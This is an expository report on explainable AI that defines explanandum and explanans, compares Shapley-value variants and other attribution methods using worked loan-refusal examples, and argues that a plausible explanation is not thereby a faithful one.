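# Explanandum and explanans in explainable AI, and the objective evaluation of explanations

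## What do "explanandum" and "explanans" mean?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain why an AI model produced a particular output. These models, especially deep neural networks, turn an input into an output using millions of parameters, which are numbers set during training. A person can learn almost nothing about a single decision by reading those numbers. Banks and hospitals still use such models, and the people responsible for the decisions or affected by them ask for reasons. Researchers have responded with many methods, which produce explanations ranging from coloured images to rules and sentences.

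In an explanation, philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum (plural explananda) and the information that explains it the explanans (plural explanantia). Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan application. The refusal is the explanandum. If the bank writes to the applicant that her debt was too high for her income, that sentence is a candidate explanans. It is only a candidate because it may be false (perhaps her postcode was the deciding factor), and even a true sentence about her debt may have nothing to do with the refusal.

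### Hempel and Oppenheim's account

The standard definitions come from two philosophers of science. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, took both parts to consist of language. Their explanandum is the sentence that describes a phenomenon, and they add that they do not mean the phenomenon itself. Their explanans is the set of sentences that someone puts forward to account for it. Some of these sentences state particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and others state general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ. Together they must yield the description E of the phenomenon:

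C₁, …, Cₖ, L₁, …, Lᵣ ⟹ E

One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops a little and then rises fast. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube containing mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury expand with heat, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly. It follows that the tube widens first, so the mercury sinks, and that the mercury then warms and rises.

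Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on an adequate explanans:

1. The explanandum must follow from it by logic.
2. It must contain at least one general law, and the derivation must need that law.
3. It must have empirical content, so that an experiment or observation could test it, at least in principle.
4. Its sentences must be true.

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). The bank's letter does not meet its standard because it cites no law. The refusal would follow if the letter included two statements: "the model refuses every application in which debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income", and "yours come to 55 per cent". Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a similar gap in the statement that a car overturned "because" a tyre blew out. Nobody could have predicted the accident from the blown tyre alone, and they hold that a complete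 explanans, if known in time, would have allowed someone to predict the explanandum.

It is less clear whether the bank's 40 per cent rule counts as a law. A law has to support claims about what would happen in cases that have not arisen. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gives an example of a statement that does not in *The First Decade (1948-57)*. Even if all the apples in his refrigerator are yellow, this does not explain the colour of any of them, because a red apple would not turn yellow if he put it inside. Similarly, "Everyone refused in March lived north of the river" may be an accident of who applied, whereas the 40 per cent rule, if it describes how the model computes its output, also covers future applicants. The rule would still not be a fundamental law on the strict version of the 1948 account, because it mentions one particular object, the bank's model. But Salmon points out that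 Galileo's law of falling bodies fails for the same reason, since it mentions the earth, and Hempel and Oppenheim admit such statements as derived laws when they follow from fundamental ones.

Hempel later reconsidered the truth condition. The 1948 paper had rejected the weaker requirement that the available evidence strongly support the explanans, because an explanation could then be correct one year and incorrect the next. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) called that argument questionable and kept both the notion of a true explanation and that of a well-confirmed one. For a model whose inner workings nobody can read, people can usually show only that an explanation is well confirmed.

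A different objection did more damage to the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates it with a flagpole and its shadow. Because light travels in straight lines, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan α when the sun is at an angle α above the horizon. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. This derivation meets all four conditions and seems to explain the shadow's length. But the formula can be rearranged as h = s · tan α, and deriving the pole's height from the shadow's length meets the same conditions. Nobody thinks the shadow's length explains why the pole is ten metres high. Salmon attributes the difference to the fact that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round.

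Hempel knew a version of this case from his colleague Bromberger that used a viewing angle instead of a shadow. If a pole fills an angle of 45 degrees for an observer on the ground 80 feet away, it must be 80 feet high. Hempel granted that nobody would ordinarily call this an explanation of the height, but he doubted that the asymmetry was fundamental. People say that one can change the angle by changing the pole and not the other way round. He replied that if the distance stays fixed, any change in the angle comes with a change in the pole's length. This reply is weak because the change still starts at the pole, and in the shadow version the shadow lengthens over an afternoon while the pole stays the same. His better reason for doubt was that "cause" itself needs an account, and he did not want to base a theory of explanation on a notion he regarded as unclear.

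The flagpole problem also arises with loans. If the model refuses all applications with a ratio above 40 per cent and no others, anyone can deduce from a refusal that the applicant's ratio exceeds 40 per cent, but the refusal does not explain her debts. A sound derivation can also include irrelevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of table salt that a witch has hexed: all hexed salt dissolves in water, this sample is hexed, so it dissolves. Similarly, a bank could write that the model refuses every left-handed applicant with a ratio above 40 per cent, and that this applicant is left-handed with a ratio of 55. Both statements would be true and the refusal would follow from them, but she would wrongly think that being left-handed mattered. The fault in these cases lies in the explanatory link, the relation by which the explanans is supposed to account for the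 explanandum. That relation may be causal or merely statistical, and logic alone does not settle which.

### The version adopted in explainable AI

In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) took up the old terms "explanandum" and "explanans" because the word "explanation" was no longer useful. In the papers they reviewed, it could mean a simpler approximation of a complex model, an assignment of causal responsibility, a set of features that contributed to a prediction, or a function that turns something obscure into something less obscure. Researchers who used the same word were working on different problems, so their results could not be compared.

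Their remedy separates four things. The explanandum is what someone wants described. The explanation is "the process of describing one or more facts" in a way that helps a person understand something about them. The explanans is the output of that process. Interpretation is the assignment of meaning to that output. For instance, when a program colours the pixels of a photograph, somebody has to decide that red stands for high values and then say what a high value shows about the model. If red pixels cover a chicken's beak, a viewer may conclude that the model recognised the beak and connected it with the class "chicken". That conclusion is an interpretation and is not part of the coloured picture.

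Palacio and colleagues also require the explanandum to be an undisputed fact, since a description of something doubtful could never be settled. For AI models, they find such facts at the lowest mathematical level: the values of a network's parameters, the equations that connect them, the error computed on one input, and the gradient of that error (how steeply it changes as the input changes). Nobody can contest these unless there is a programming bug. For example, "The model gave this application a refusal score of 0.8" qualifies because anyone with the model and the application can rerun the computation, while "The model is prejudiced against young people" doesn't qualify because people can dispute it.

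This makes for clean definitions, but the applicant often wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly, and fairness is not among the parameters. Palacio and colleagues class such matters as non-functional requirements, things people expect of a model besides correct output. They rely on interpretation to connect the low-level facts to these requirements. Much of what matters to people therefore depends on interpretation, a step they say most XAI papers neglect.

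Their definition is also more permissive than Hempel and Oppenheim's. It requires only a description that aids understanding, not a law, a deduction or a cause, whereas philosophers of science have mostly been careful to distinguish explaining from merely describing. They even argue that fidelity to the model is guaranteed, because the process applies a well-defined function to valid facts. This argument is insufficient, because a function that returned the same grey square for every photograph would also be well defined, and nobody would learn anything about the model from it.

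### The common kinds of explanans

A handful of methods come up throughout the literature.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. The features might be debt, income and age for a loan application, or pixels or patches for a photograph. A heatmap is a feature attribution shown as colours over the image, so that regions with high numbers stand out. Grad-CAM, a widely used algorithm for image classifiers, produces heatmaps.

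A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short linear formula, fitted to imitate a complex one, either for all inputs or only near one input. People can read the surrogate even when they cannot read the original. The risk is that the two models may produce the same outputs in different ways.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a surrogate around a single input. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's weights serve as a feature attribution that is valid only near that input.

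Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In XAI, the players are features. Suppose the refusal score is 0.2 when the model has neither the applicant's debt nor her income, 0.5 with the debt alone, 0.3 with the income alone and 0.8 with both. Debt adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Income adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.6, which equals the rise in the score from 0.2 to 0.8. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) approximates the values from a sample of altered inputs. A baseline must also replace any feature that the model "does not have", and the choice of baseline affects the result.

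A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have led to a different output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be told, "With 4,000 more in yearly income, you would have received the loan." The explanans is another input, in this case a fictitious applicant much like the real one, and it doesn't assign a number to each feature. Methods usually look for a small change because a large one would be of little use to the applicant.

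### Three methods side by side

To show how their vocabulary is useful, Palacio and colleagues ask three questions about each of three methods. The "what" question concerns the kinds of object the method takes in and produces. The "how" question concerns the procedure in between. The "why" question concerns whether the interpretation of the result rests on a causal link or a weaker one. The methods are LIME, SHAP and MDNet, a network that diagnoses bladder cancer from medical images. MDNet writes a short diagnosis and, for each word, supplies a map of attention weights, which show how heavily it drew on each region of the image while producing that word.

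| | LIME | SHAP | MDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | One input and the model's prediction for it | One input and the model's prediction for it | Activations inside the model |
| What comes out | Weights of a linear surrogate | Weights of a linear surrogate | A 14 × 14 grid of attention weights for each word |
| How | Alter the input, query the model, fit the surrogate | The same steps, with constraints that single out one solution | Train an attention module along with the model, then compute a grid for each word |
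| Causal reading | None | None | None |
| Non-causal reading | Influence of each feature near this input | Average contribution of each feature to the prediction | Approximate attention of the model while it generates a word |

Users can display the output of LIME, SHAP and MDNet as heatmaps, which is why it helps to identify what each one explains. LIME and SHAP produce the same type of output by nearly the same method, but LIME's numbers represent local influence, while SHAP's represent shares of the prediction. MDNet's heatmaps look similar but have a different explanandum, the activations inside the network. A reader who tried to choose the best of the three heatmaps would be comparing answers to different questions.

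The causal row is empty. Palacio and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP cannot support causal readings because the altered inputs may resemble nothing that occurs in reality (such as an applicant aged 19 with thirty years of employment) and because a surrogate is never a perfect copy of the original model. For MDNet, researchers have disputed whether attention weights show what the name suggests. Palacio and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are worthless. Someone who discovers that a model is unfair can still stop using it without knowing the cause.

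They prefer methods that look inside the model, unlike LIME and SHAP, which treat it as a black box and use only its inputs and outputs. They cite 2020 work by Slack and colleagues in which specially built networks fooled both methods, and infer that inputs and outputs alone are not enough of an explanandum. The attack shows that whoever builds a model can manipulate black-box explanations, but not that looking inside the model is safe. The dispute over attention suggests that internal quantities are easy to misread as well.

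### The explanandum as a triple

Later work by an overlapping group made the terms more exact. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to score explanations, keep the Handbook's definitions and build a list of seven desirable qualities on them. The notation for the review, in DFKI's *Terminology & Notation* (DFKI is the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence), treats a model as a function θ that gives a score θ(x, y) to every pair of an input x and a possible label y. The model's prediction for x is the label with the highest score:

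ŷₓ = argmax over y of θ(x, y)

An explanandum is then the triple (θ, x, y), and the explanans that a method returns for it is e_{θ,x,y}.

Two methods address the same explanandum only if all three entries in the triple match. If the bank retrains its model, θ changes, so this month's refusal is a different explanandum from last month's and needs its own explanans, even if the applicant and the outcome are the same. The label y can also differ from the prediction. One can ask what raised the score for "refuse" or what kept the score for "approve" down, and these are separate questions when a model has more than two labels. Some explananda, such as a model's behaviour over many inputs or the role of a component inside it, have no single x and y, so the triple does not cover them.

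### Where usage conflicts

The agreement between the Handbook and the 2025 review is weak evidence of how the field uses these words, because the two teams share members and an institute. Other authors use them differently, and two of the differences cause confusion.

For Hempel and Oppenheim in 1948, the explanandum and the explanans were both sentences, though by 1962 Hempel was using "explanandum" for both the statement and the phenomenon, and said so. In XAI both are usually data. The explanandum is a triple and the explanans is a grid of numbers. Unlike a sentence, a grid of numbers is neither true nor false and entails nothing, so the first and fourth of the 1948 conditions don't apply to a heatmap. They apply again once somebody interprets it, for example as the claim that the debt figure raised the refusal score more than any other feature did. Testing whether an explanans is correct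 therefore requires first deciding which claim it stands for.

The other conflict is over whether "explanation" means the tool or its output. Palacio and colleagues use the word for the process, and Dembinsky and colleagues use it for the algorithm. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions from software engineering and proposes a different one, in which an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of an explanandum, in a given context and with a given goal. It calls whatever produces the information the explainer, or the means. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) likewise defines an explanation as a product, a representation of a model in some language for an audience and a purpose. So "the explanation is wrong" can be a complaint about an algorithm in one paper and about a single heatmap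 in another. Even the Handbook is inconsistent, since its formal definition of interpretation assigns meaning "to an explanation" where the surrounding text makes clear that the explanans is meant.

Surrogate models are even harder to classify, because a surrogate is the output of a procedure and can itself compute predictions for new inputs. DFKI counts the whole surrogate as the explanans, while Palacio and colleagues count only its weights.

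In this report, the explanandum is whatever someone wants explained about a model. It should specify the model, and the input and output if there is a single one. The explanans is the output of an explanation method, such as a heatmap, a rule, a sentence or a surrogate model. The explanation method is the procedure that produces the explanans, even where a source calls that procedure the "explanation". The interpretation is the meaning a person reads into the explanans. The report uses "explanation" on its own for all of these together, where the differences between them don't matter, and in established names such as "counterfactual explanation".

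## What exactly is explained when a model's decision is explained?

A request to explain a bank's decision can mean several things. Specifying the triple (θ, x, y) narrows the request to one model, one applicant and one label, but still leaves several questions open. Some questions about a decision do not concern a single output. The table lists the main explananda for a model that computes a refusal score and refuses every applicant whose score reaches a threshold.

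| Explanandum | Question in the loan case |
|---|---|
| The score | Why is her refusal score 0.8? |
| The chosen class | Why did her score reach the threshold? |
| One class against another | Why did the model refuse her and not refer her to a loan officer? |
| The model's uncertainty | Why is the prediction for her so uncertain? |
| The model's error | Why did the model give a high score to someone who repaid? |
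| Behaviour over many inputs | Which features affect the scores of applicants in general? |
| An internal element | What makes this unit in the network respond? |
| The real-world outcome | Why do borrowers fail to repay? |

### One decision, several explananda

The answers can differ even when the model, the applicant and the features stay the same. In the earlier example, the refusal score was 0.2 with neither debt nor income, 0.5 with debt alone, 0.3 with income alone and 0.8 with both, which gave Shapley values of 0.4 for debt and 0.2 for income. If the explanandum is instead the refusal itself, coded as 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "approve", the same scores give different Shapley values. If the bank refuses at 0.6 or above, neither feature alone is enough for a refusal, and each receives 0.5. If the bank refuses at 0.4 or above, debt alone is enough and income alone is not, so debt receives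 1 and income 0.

The explanation also depends on which alternative a person has in mind. Suppose the model can approve an application, refer it to a loan officer or refuse it. It gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50 without the information that the applicant is self-employed, and 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50 with it. The information leaves the probability of refusal unchanged, but refusal goes from 1.7 to 3.3 times as probable as approval, and from 2.5 to 1.4 times as probable as referral. An applicant who asks "why not approval?" should therefore be told that her self-employment counted towards refusal, and one who asks "why not referral?" that it counted against refusal.

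A model's uncertainty can also be explained. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge or data and shrinks as more data arrive, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the process that generates the data and cannot be reduced. The paper uses a method by Bley and colleagues to attribute predictive uncertainty, which combines the two, to features. The method takes many predictions from one network while randomly switching off parts of it, computes a feature attribution for each prediction, and takes the variance of each feature's attributions. If debt adds 0.4 to the refusal score every time, while income adds anything between 0 and 0.4, the method assigns all of the uncertainty to income, even though debt matters more to the score.

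Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, trace much of the confusion in the field to unstated explananda. They name three: the model's prediction, the real outcome it predicts, and an element inside the model. A borrower may default because she lost her job, while a model without any data on her job predicted the default from her debts, so explaining the prediction does not explain the default. Similarly, explaining when a neuron (a single unit in a network) responds to pictures of wings does not explain why the model recognised a bird. Freiesleben and König report that switching off such a neuron changes a bird classifier's output only marginally, if at all.

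### Purpose, explanans and explanatory link

Freiesleben and König want researchers to choose a purpose first, because the purpose determines the explanandum, and then to state what they are using to explain it and how the two are connected. Different purposes can require different explanations of the same loan refusal. An applicant who wants to know how to get the loan next time has no use for a counterfactual explanation in which she is ten years younger. If she wants to contest the refusal, that counterfactual may be the most useful, because it points to age discrimination.

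*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches explananda to four groups of people. Developers and validators, such as auditors, mostly need to know how a model behaves in general, and developers often also need to know what happens inside it. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, and the subjects of a decision mostly need explanations of single cases. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a person's purpose can matter more than her role. An applicant who suspects that the bank turns down young people cannot establish this from her own refusal, so she needs to know how the model treats many applicants.

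According to Freiesleben and König, the explanans can refer to the inputs to the model, the real-world quantities behind those inputs, all or part of the dataset, or elements inside the model. The first two are easy to confuse. "Debt" in an explanans may mean the figure on the application form or the money the applicant owes, and these differ if somebody made a typing error.

The explanatory link may be an association or a cause. "Refused applicants tend to have high debts" states an association. "With a lower debt figure, her score would have been lower" states a cause, because it means that the figure made a difference to the score. Freiesleben and König consider causal links more desirable but harder to establish. A causal claim must also specify what somebody would change. If a clerk lowers only the debt figure on the form, the score may fall by more than if the applicant pays off the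 debt, because she would be spending savings that the model also takes into account.

### Three choices in removal-based methods

Many explanation methods measure a feature's influence by taking it away. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this principle in 26 methods, including SHAP and LIME, and described each of them by three choices:

1. The removal rule specifies what output to use when only some of the features are available. It gives a value F(x_S) for any set S of features that remain.
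2. The target quantity is the number to watch as features disappear. It turns F(x_S) into a value v(S).
3. The summary condenses the values v(S), of which there are 2ᵈ for d features, into one number per feature or a short list of important features.

Any removal rule can be combined with any target quantity and any summary. Specifying a method requires all three, but they are not always enough. L2X and REAL-X, which both select the most important features, use the same three but produce different explanations because they train their surrogate models differently.

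The target quantity determines the explanandum. SHAP and LIME use the prediction, v(S) = F(x_S). Other methods use the error, v(S) = −ℓ(F(x_S), y), where y is now the true outcome and ℓ measures how far the prediction is from it. The minus sign makes v larger when the prediction is better. Suppose the bank makes an exception and lends to a man with the same scores as the refused applicant, and he repays in full. His correct refusal score was therefore 0. If ℓ is the distance from 0, the values are −0.2 with neither feature, −0.5 with debt, −0.3 with income and −0.8 with both, and the Shapley values are −0.4 for debt and −0.2 for income. Debt raised his score by 0.4, which made the prediction worse by the same amount. The bank cannot do this calculation for the woman it refused, because it will never find out whether she would have repaid.

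Averaging the error over a whole dataset changes the explanandum again, to the model's overall accuracy. Permutation tests explain this accuracy by shuffling one feature's values among the inputs and measuring how much worse the model performs. Shapley Effects instead compares predictions from some of the features with the model's predictions from all of them. It shows which features affect the outputs, whether or not they improve accuracy.

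Different summaries of the same values v(S) give different numbers. With the original refusal scores, debt gets 0.5 and income 0.3 when each is removed alone from the full set, but 0.3 and 0.1 when each is added alone to the empty set. The Shapley values lie in between, at 0.4 for debt and 0.2 for income. Of the three summaries, only the Shapley values add up to the full rise of 0.6.

The removal rule can change what a method explains. Some methods train a separate model for each set of features, so the outputs for the smaller sets do not come from the bank's model, and the first entry of the triple has changed. Others replace pixels with zeros or grey, or blur them. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove features, since a large object such as a mountain remains visible. Still others fill the gaps with values drawn from real data, and researchers disagree about which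 data to use.

### Two features that are always equal

An example by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reduces this disagreement to two features and a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the first feature is the bank's own record of whether an applicant has missed a payment, and the second is a credit bureau's copy of that record. Each is 1 (missed) or 0 (not missed) with probability one half, and the two always agree. The model outputs the first record and ignores the second:

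f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

The input to explain is (1, 1), so the output is 1. The average output over all applicants is 0.5.

There are two ways to fill in a missing record. The interventional rule keeps the known record fixed and draws the missing one from all applicants, as if the two had nothing to do with each other:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional rule, which some authors call observational, draws the missing record only from applicants who share the known one:

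v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The rules give these expected outputs:

| Known records | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bank's record only | 1 | 1 |
| Bureau's copy only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two rules give different results only when the bureau's copy alone is known. Under the interventional rule, the bank's record is 0 in half of the draws and 1 in the rest, so the expected output is 0.5. Under the conditional rule, everyone whose bureau copy is 1 also has a 1 in the bank's record, so the expected output is 1.

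Averaging what each record adds over the two possible orders gives the interventional Shapley values:

φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5

φ₂ = ½ [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

The conditional values are:

φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

φ₂ = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between this output and the average. The interventional rule gives all of it to the record that the model uses. The conditional rule splits it equally, because whichever record comes first already reveals the output.

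The two versions agree when features are independent and differ more as the features become more correlated. If the two records matched for only 75 per cent of applicants, the conditional values would be 0.375 and 0.125, while the interventional values would still be 0.5 and 0. The conditional values therefore depend on how the features are correlated in the population as well as on the model.

People often justify Shapley values with a theorem that no other way of dividing a total meets certain reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the theorem takes the values v(S) as given and does not determine how to obtain them from a model. Different ways of obtaining them give very different results. A method's name does not always identify which way it uses. According to Janzing and colleagues, the inventors of SHAP defined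 it with the conditional rule and used the interventional rule as an easier approximation. Covert and colleagues confirm that SHAP's software uses the interventional rule by default.

### The case for the interventional version

Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They treat the algorithm's inputs as causes of its output and distinguish a person's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. These normally match, but an experimenter can set some of the numbers by hand without affecting the others, which keep their usual distribution. The expected output is then exactly what the interventional rule computes. The argument needs no knowledge of causes in the outside world because it concerns only the step from input to output.

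This seems to contradict Palacio and colleagues, who said SHAP can't be interpreted causally. Specifying the cause and the effect resolves part of the conflict. Janzing and colleagues claim that changing a number on the form changes the score, not that changing the applicant's circumstances would change her chance of repaying.

Sundararajan and Najmi rely on a condition called Dummy, under which a feature that never affects the output must receive a value of zero. The conditional rule violates this condition, as the bureau's copy shows. They found the same violation on real data, with a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes in 442 patients. The model uses only three of ten features, but the conditional rule also gave non-zero values to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could see such a value and wrongly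 conclude that it does.

They also found that the conditional rule has a practical fault when every measurement in the data is unique, as often happens with blood tests. Once the rule fixes a patient's value for one feature, she is the only patient who matches. Whichever feature comes first is then assigned the whole difference from the average, and all features end up with equal values, whatever the model does. Averaging over patients with similar measurements avoids this, but the results depend on how similar the measurements have to be. The problem comes from estimating the conditional expectation from limited data, and it would not arise if one knew the true distribution.

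Sundararajan and Najmi's alternative, Baseline Shapley, replaces missing features with the values of a single reference input. It gave all seven unused features an attribution of zero.

### The case for the conditional version

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither interventional nor conditional values are right in general. It describes interventional values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data", and argues that the better choice depends on the application.

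Their example for the conditional version comes from cancer research, where biologists want to know which genes affect the response to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. Then they fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. A biologist wants both of two correlated genes on the list of genes to test, regardless of which one the model picked.

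The explanandum here is the drug response, not the prediction. The conditional values still come from the model, so they can be informative about the response only if the model predicts it well. When Chen and colleagues instead fitted an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features, the interventional values did about as well as the conditional ones. Fitting it took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional calculation.

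For the interventional version, they used data from a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced the features with their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to certain in advance. Their model was a logistic regression, which is linear on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of default), and for a linear model the interventional value of a feature is

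φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average. This is exactly how much the log odds change when somebody replaces xᵢ with μᵢ. The experiment illustrates what interventional values measure, but it is weak evidence that they help applicants, who cannot set their age to the average.

Chen and colleagues also see a benefit in the property that worries Sundararajan and Najmi. They trained a model on health survey data to predict death within five years and left out body mass index. The conditional rule still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with features that the model uses, such as waist circumference. They suggest that the rule could also reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers had excluded. Both sides describe the calculation correctly. A non-zero conditional value for ethnicity means that knowing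 someone's ethnicity would change one's expectation of the model's output, even if the model does not take ethnicity as an input. An audit report that does not state that the explanatory link is association rather than causation therefore invites the mistake that Sundararajan and Najmi describe.

Covert and colleagues defend the conditional rule on more theoretical grounds, as the only removal rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In the example of the two records, anyone who knows that the bureau's copy is 1, and that the copies always match, should expect an output of 1, not 0.5. But this argument is about what an observer should expect, while Janzing and colleagues are concerned with what the algorithm does with its inputs.

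Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that Shapley-value explanations generally fail to serve their purpose and advise against them outside narrow settings with a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply that the interventional and conditional versions are each meaningful in their proper context. In practice, both positions require users to say what the numbers mean before relying on them. The choice between versions still causes confusion. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it "a source of controversy" and cites Aas and Frye for the interventional version, although Chen and colleagues list both under the conditional one.

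### Inputs that never occur

The interventional rule also has a weakness, which is that it can run the model on inputs no applicant has. To find the expected output when only the bureau's copy is known, it uses the input (0, 1), where the bureau reports a missed payment and the bank does not. Freiesleben and König object that models are notoriously bad at handling inputs unlike their training data, and that models which fit the same data equally well give different outputs for such inputs. They argue that for most purposes people want to know how a model behaves on inputs it is at least supposed to handle well.

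A second model shows what is at stake. Let it output the bureau's copy and ignore the bank's record:

g(x₁, x₂) = x₂

For every real applicant, f and g give the same output. For the input (1, 1), the interventional values are 0.5 and 0 for f but 0 and 0.5 for g, while the conditional values are 0.25 and 0.25 for both. The interventional values differ only because they depend on the models' outputs for combinations of features that no real applicant has.

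Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to describe how the bank has treated its applicants doesn't need the distinction. But suppose the missed payment was an error and the applicant can get only one of the two records corrected this week. Her corrected application will be one of the combinations that never occurred before, and whether the correction helps her depends on whether the bank uses f or g. Freiesleben and König accept unusual inputs for debugging and for checking a model's robustness. The applicant's case is similar, because she wants to know what changing a single input does.

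### A complete statement of an explanandum

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. In their view, the definition of v(S) is often the most consequential choice in attributions based on Shapley values.

An explanation also assumes a comparison. Janzing and colleagues point out that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should have been instead. Suppose each percentage point of debt payments relative to income adds 0.01 to a linear refusal score, and an applicant's ratio is 55 per cent. Compared with the average applicant, whose ratio is 35 per cent, her debt raises her score by 0.20. Compared with approved applicants, whose average ratio is 25 per cent, it raises her score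 by 0.30.

For a refused applicant who wants to challenge the bank's stated reason, a complete statement could look like this:

| Entry | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Check whether debt was the main reason for her score, as the bank's letter claims |
| Model | The version that the bank used on the day of the refusal |
| Input | Her application as she submitted it |
| Quantity | The score for "refuse", which was 0.8 |
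| Contrast | Why 0.8 and not 0.2, the average for last year's applicants |
| Missing features | Values drawn from last year's applicants, without regard to the features that remain (the interventional rule) |

The explanans would then be one number for each entry on her form, and the explanatory link would be causal, from the entries to the score. A regulator who suspects that the same model disadvantages young people needs a different statement. Its input would be every application from a given period, its quantity would be the average score, and its contrast would be between younger and older applicants. If the model does not use age directly, the regulator would also need the conditional rule, because the interventional rule would give age a value of zero even if the model used other features as proxies for it.

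## Why is a convincing explanation not evidence of a correct one?

A complete statement of the explanandum determines what a correct answer would be, but people usually judge an answer by whether it looks right. Most readers would accept the bank's letter about the applicant's debt because lenders ought to care about debt. The explanans is therefore plausible, meaning it matches what people expect or find convincing, but it is faithful only if the model relied on her debt. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) reviews how researchers evaluate explanations and collects many warnings against confusing plausibility with faithfulness.

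### Four cases that look like two

Suppose that the model relied on either the applicant's debt, which would be sound, or her postcode, which would not, and that the explanans names one of the two.

| Model's reasoning | Explanans | What the applicant reads | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (debt) | Accurate | "Debt" | Reasonable |
| Sound (debt) | Inaccurate | "Postcode" | Odd |
| Flawed (postcode) | Accurate | "Postcode" | Odd |
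| Flawed (postcode) | Inaccurate | "Debt" | Reasonable |

If an engineer reads "debt" as the explanation for a model's decision, either the model and the explanation are both sound, or a bad explanans is hiding a bad model. If she reads "postcode", the fault may lie in the model or in the explanation method, and Nauta and colleagues point out that visual inspection cannot settle which. If she rejects the method because "postcode" looks wrong, she may be discarding the only accurate account of a discriminatory model.

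A short calculation shows how much a reasonable look is worth. Let p be the share of models that reason soundly and a the share of explanantia that are accurate, and assume the two are independent. Then

P(accurate | looks reasonable) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

If half of all models are sound, a reasonable-looking explanans is accurate with probability a, the same as any other explanans, so its appearance adds no information. If a is 0.5 and 90 per cent of models are sound, a reasonable-looking explanans is accurate 90 per cent of the time. If only 20 per cent are sound, it is accurate 20 per cent of the time, so looking reasonable is evidence against its accuracy. A reasonable appearance therefore helps only people who already have a good idea of whether the model is sound, and many people ask for an explanation because they don't. In practice appearance is even less informative, because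 an inaccurate explanans can also name another sensible reason, such as income.

High predictive accuracy does not establish that an explanation is correct either. A model that relies on postcodes may predict loan defaults well if poorer borrowers live in certain districts.

### Explaining and justifying

Freiesleben and König draw a related distinction between a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, and an explanation, which gives the actual reasons. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode and ignores their debt. "Your debt was too high" could still justify the refusal, but "Your postcode counted against you" would explain it, even if that is not a good reason. The two coincide only when the actual reasons were good, and an auditor is trying to find out whether they were.

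One criticism of heatmaps is that researchers tailor them to look compelling, so that they highlight what viewers would look at themselves and persuade them to trust the model. Over time, this fits the explanation methods to human intuition rather than to the model. In an extreme case, a system "explains" a prediction when the prediction is all it can access of the model. It can only justify the prediction, because different models could have produced the same output for quite different reasons.

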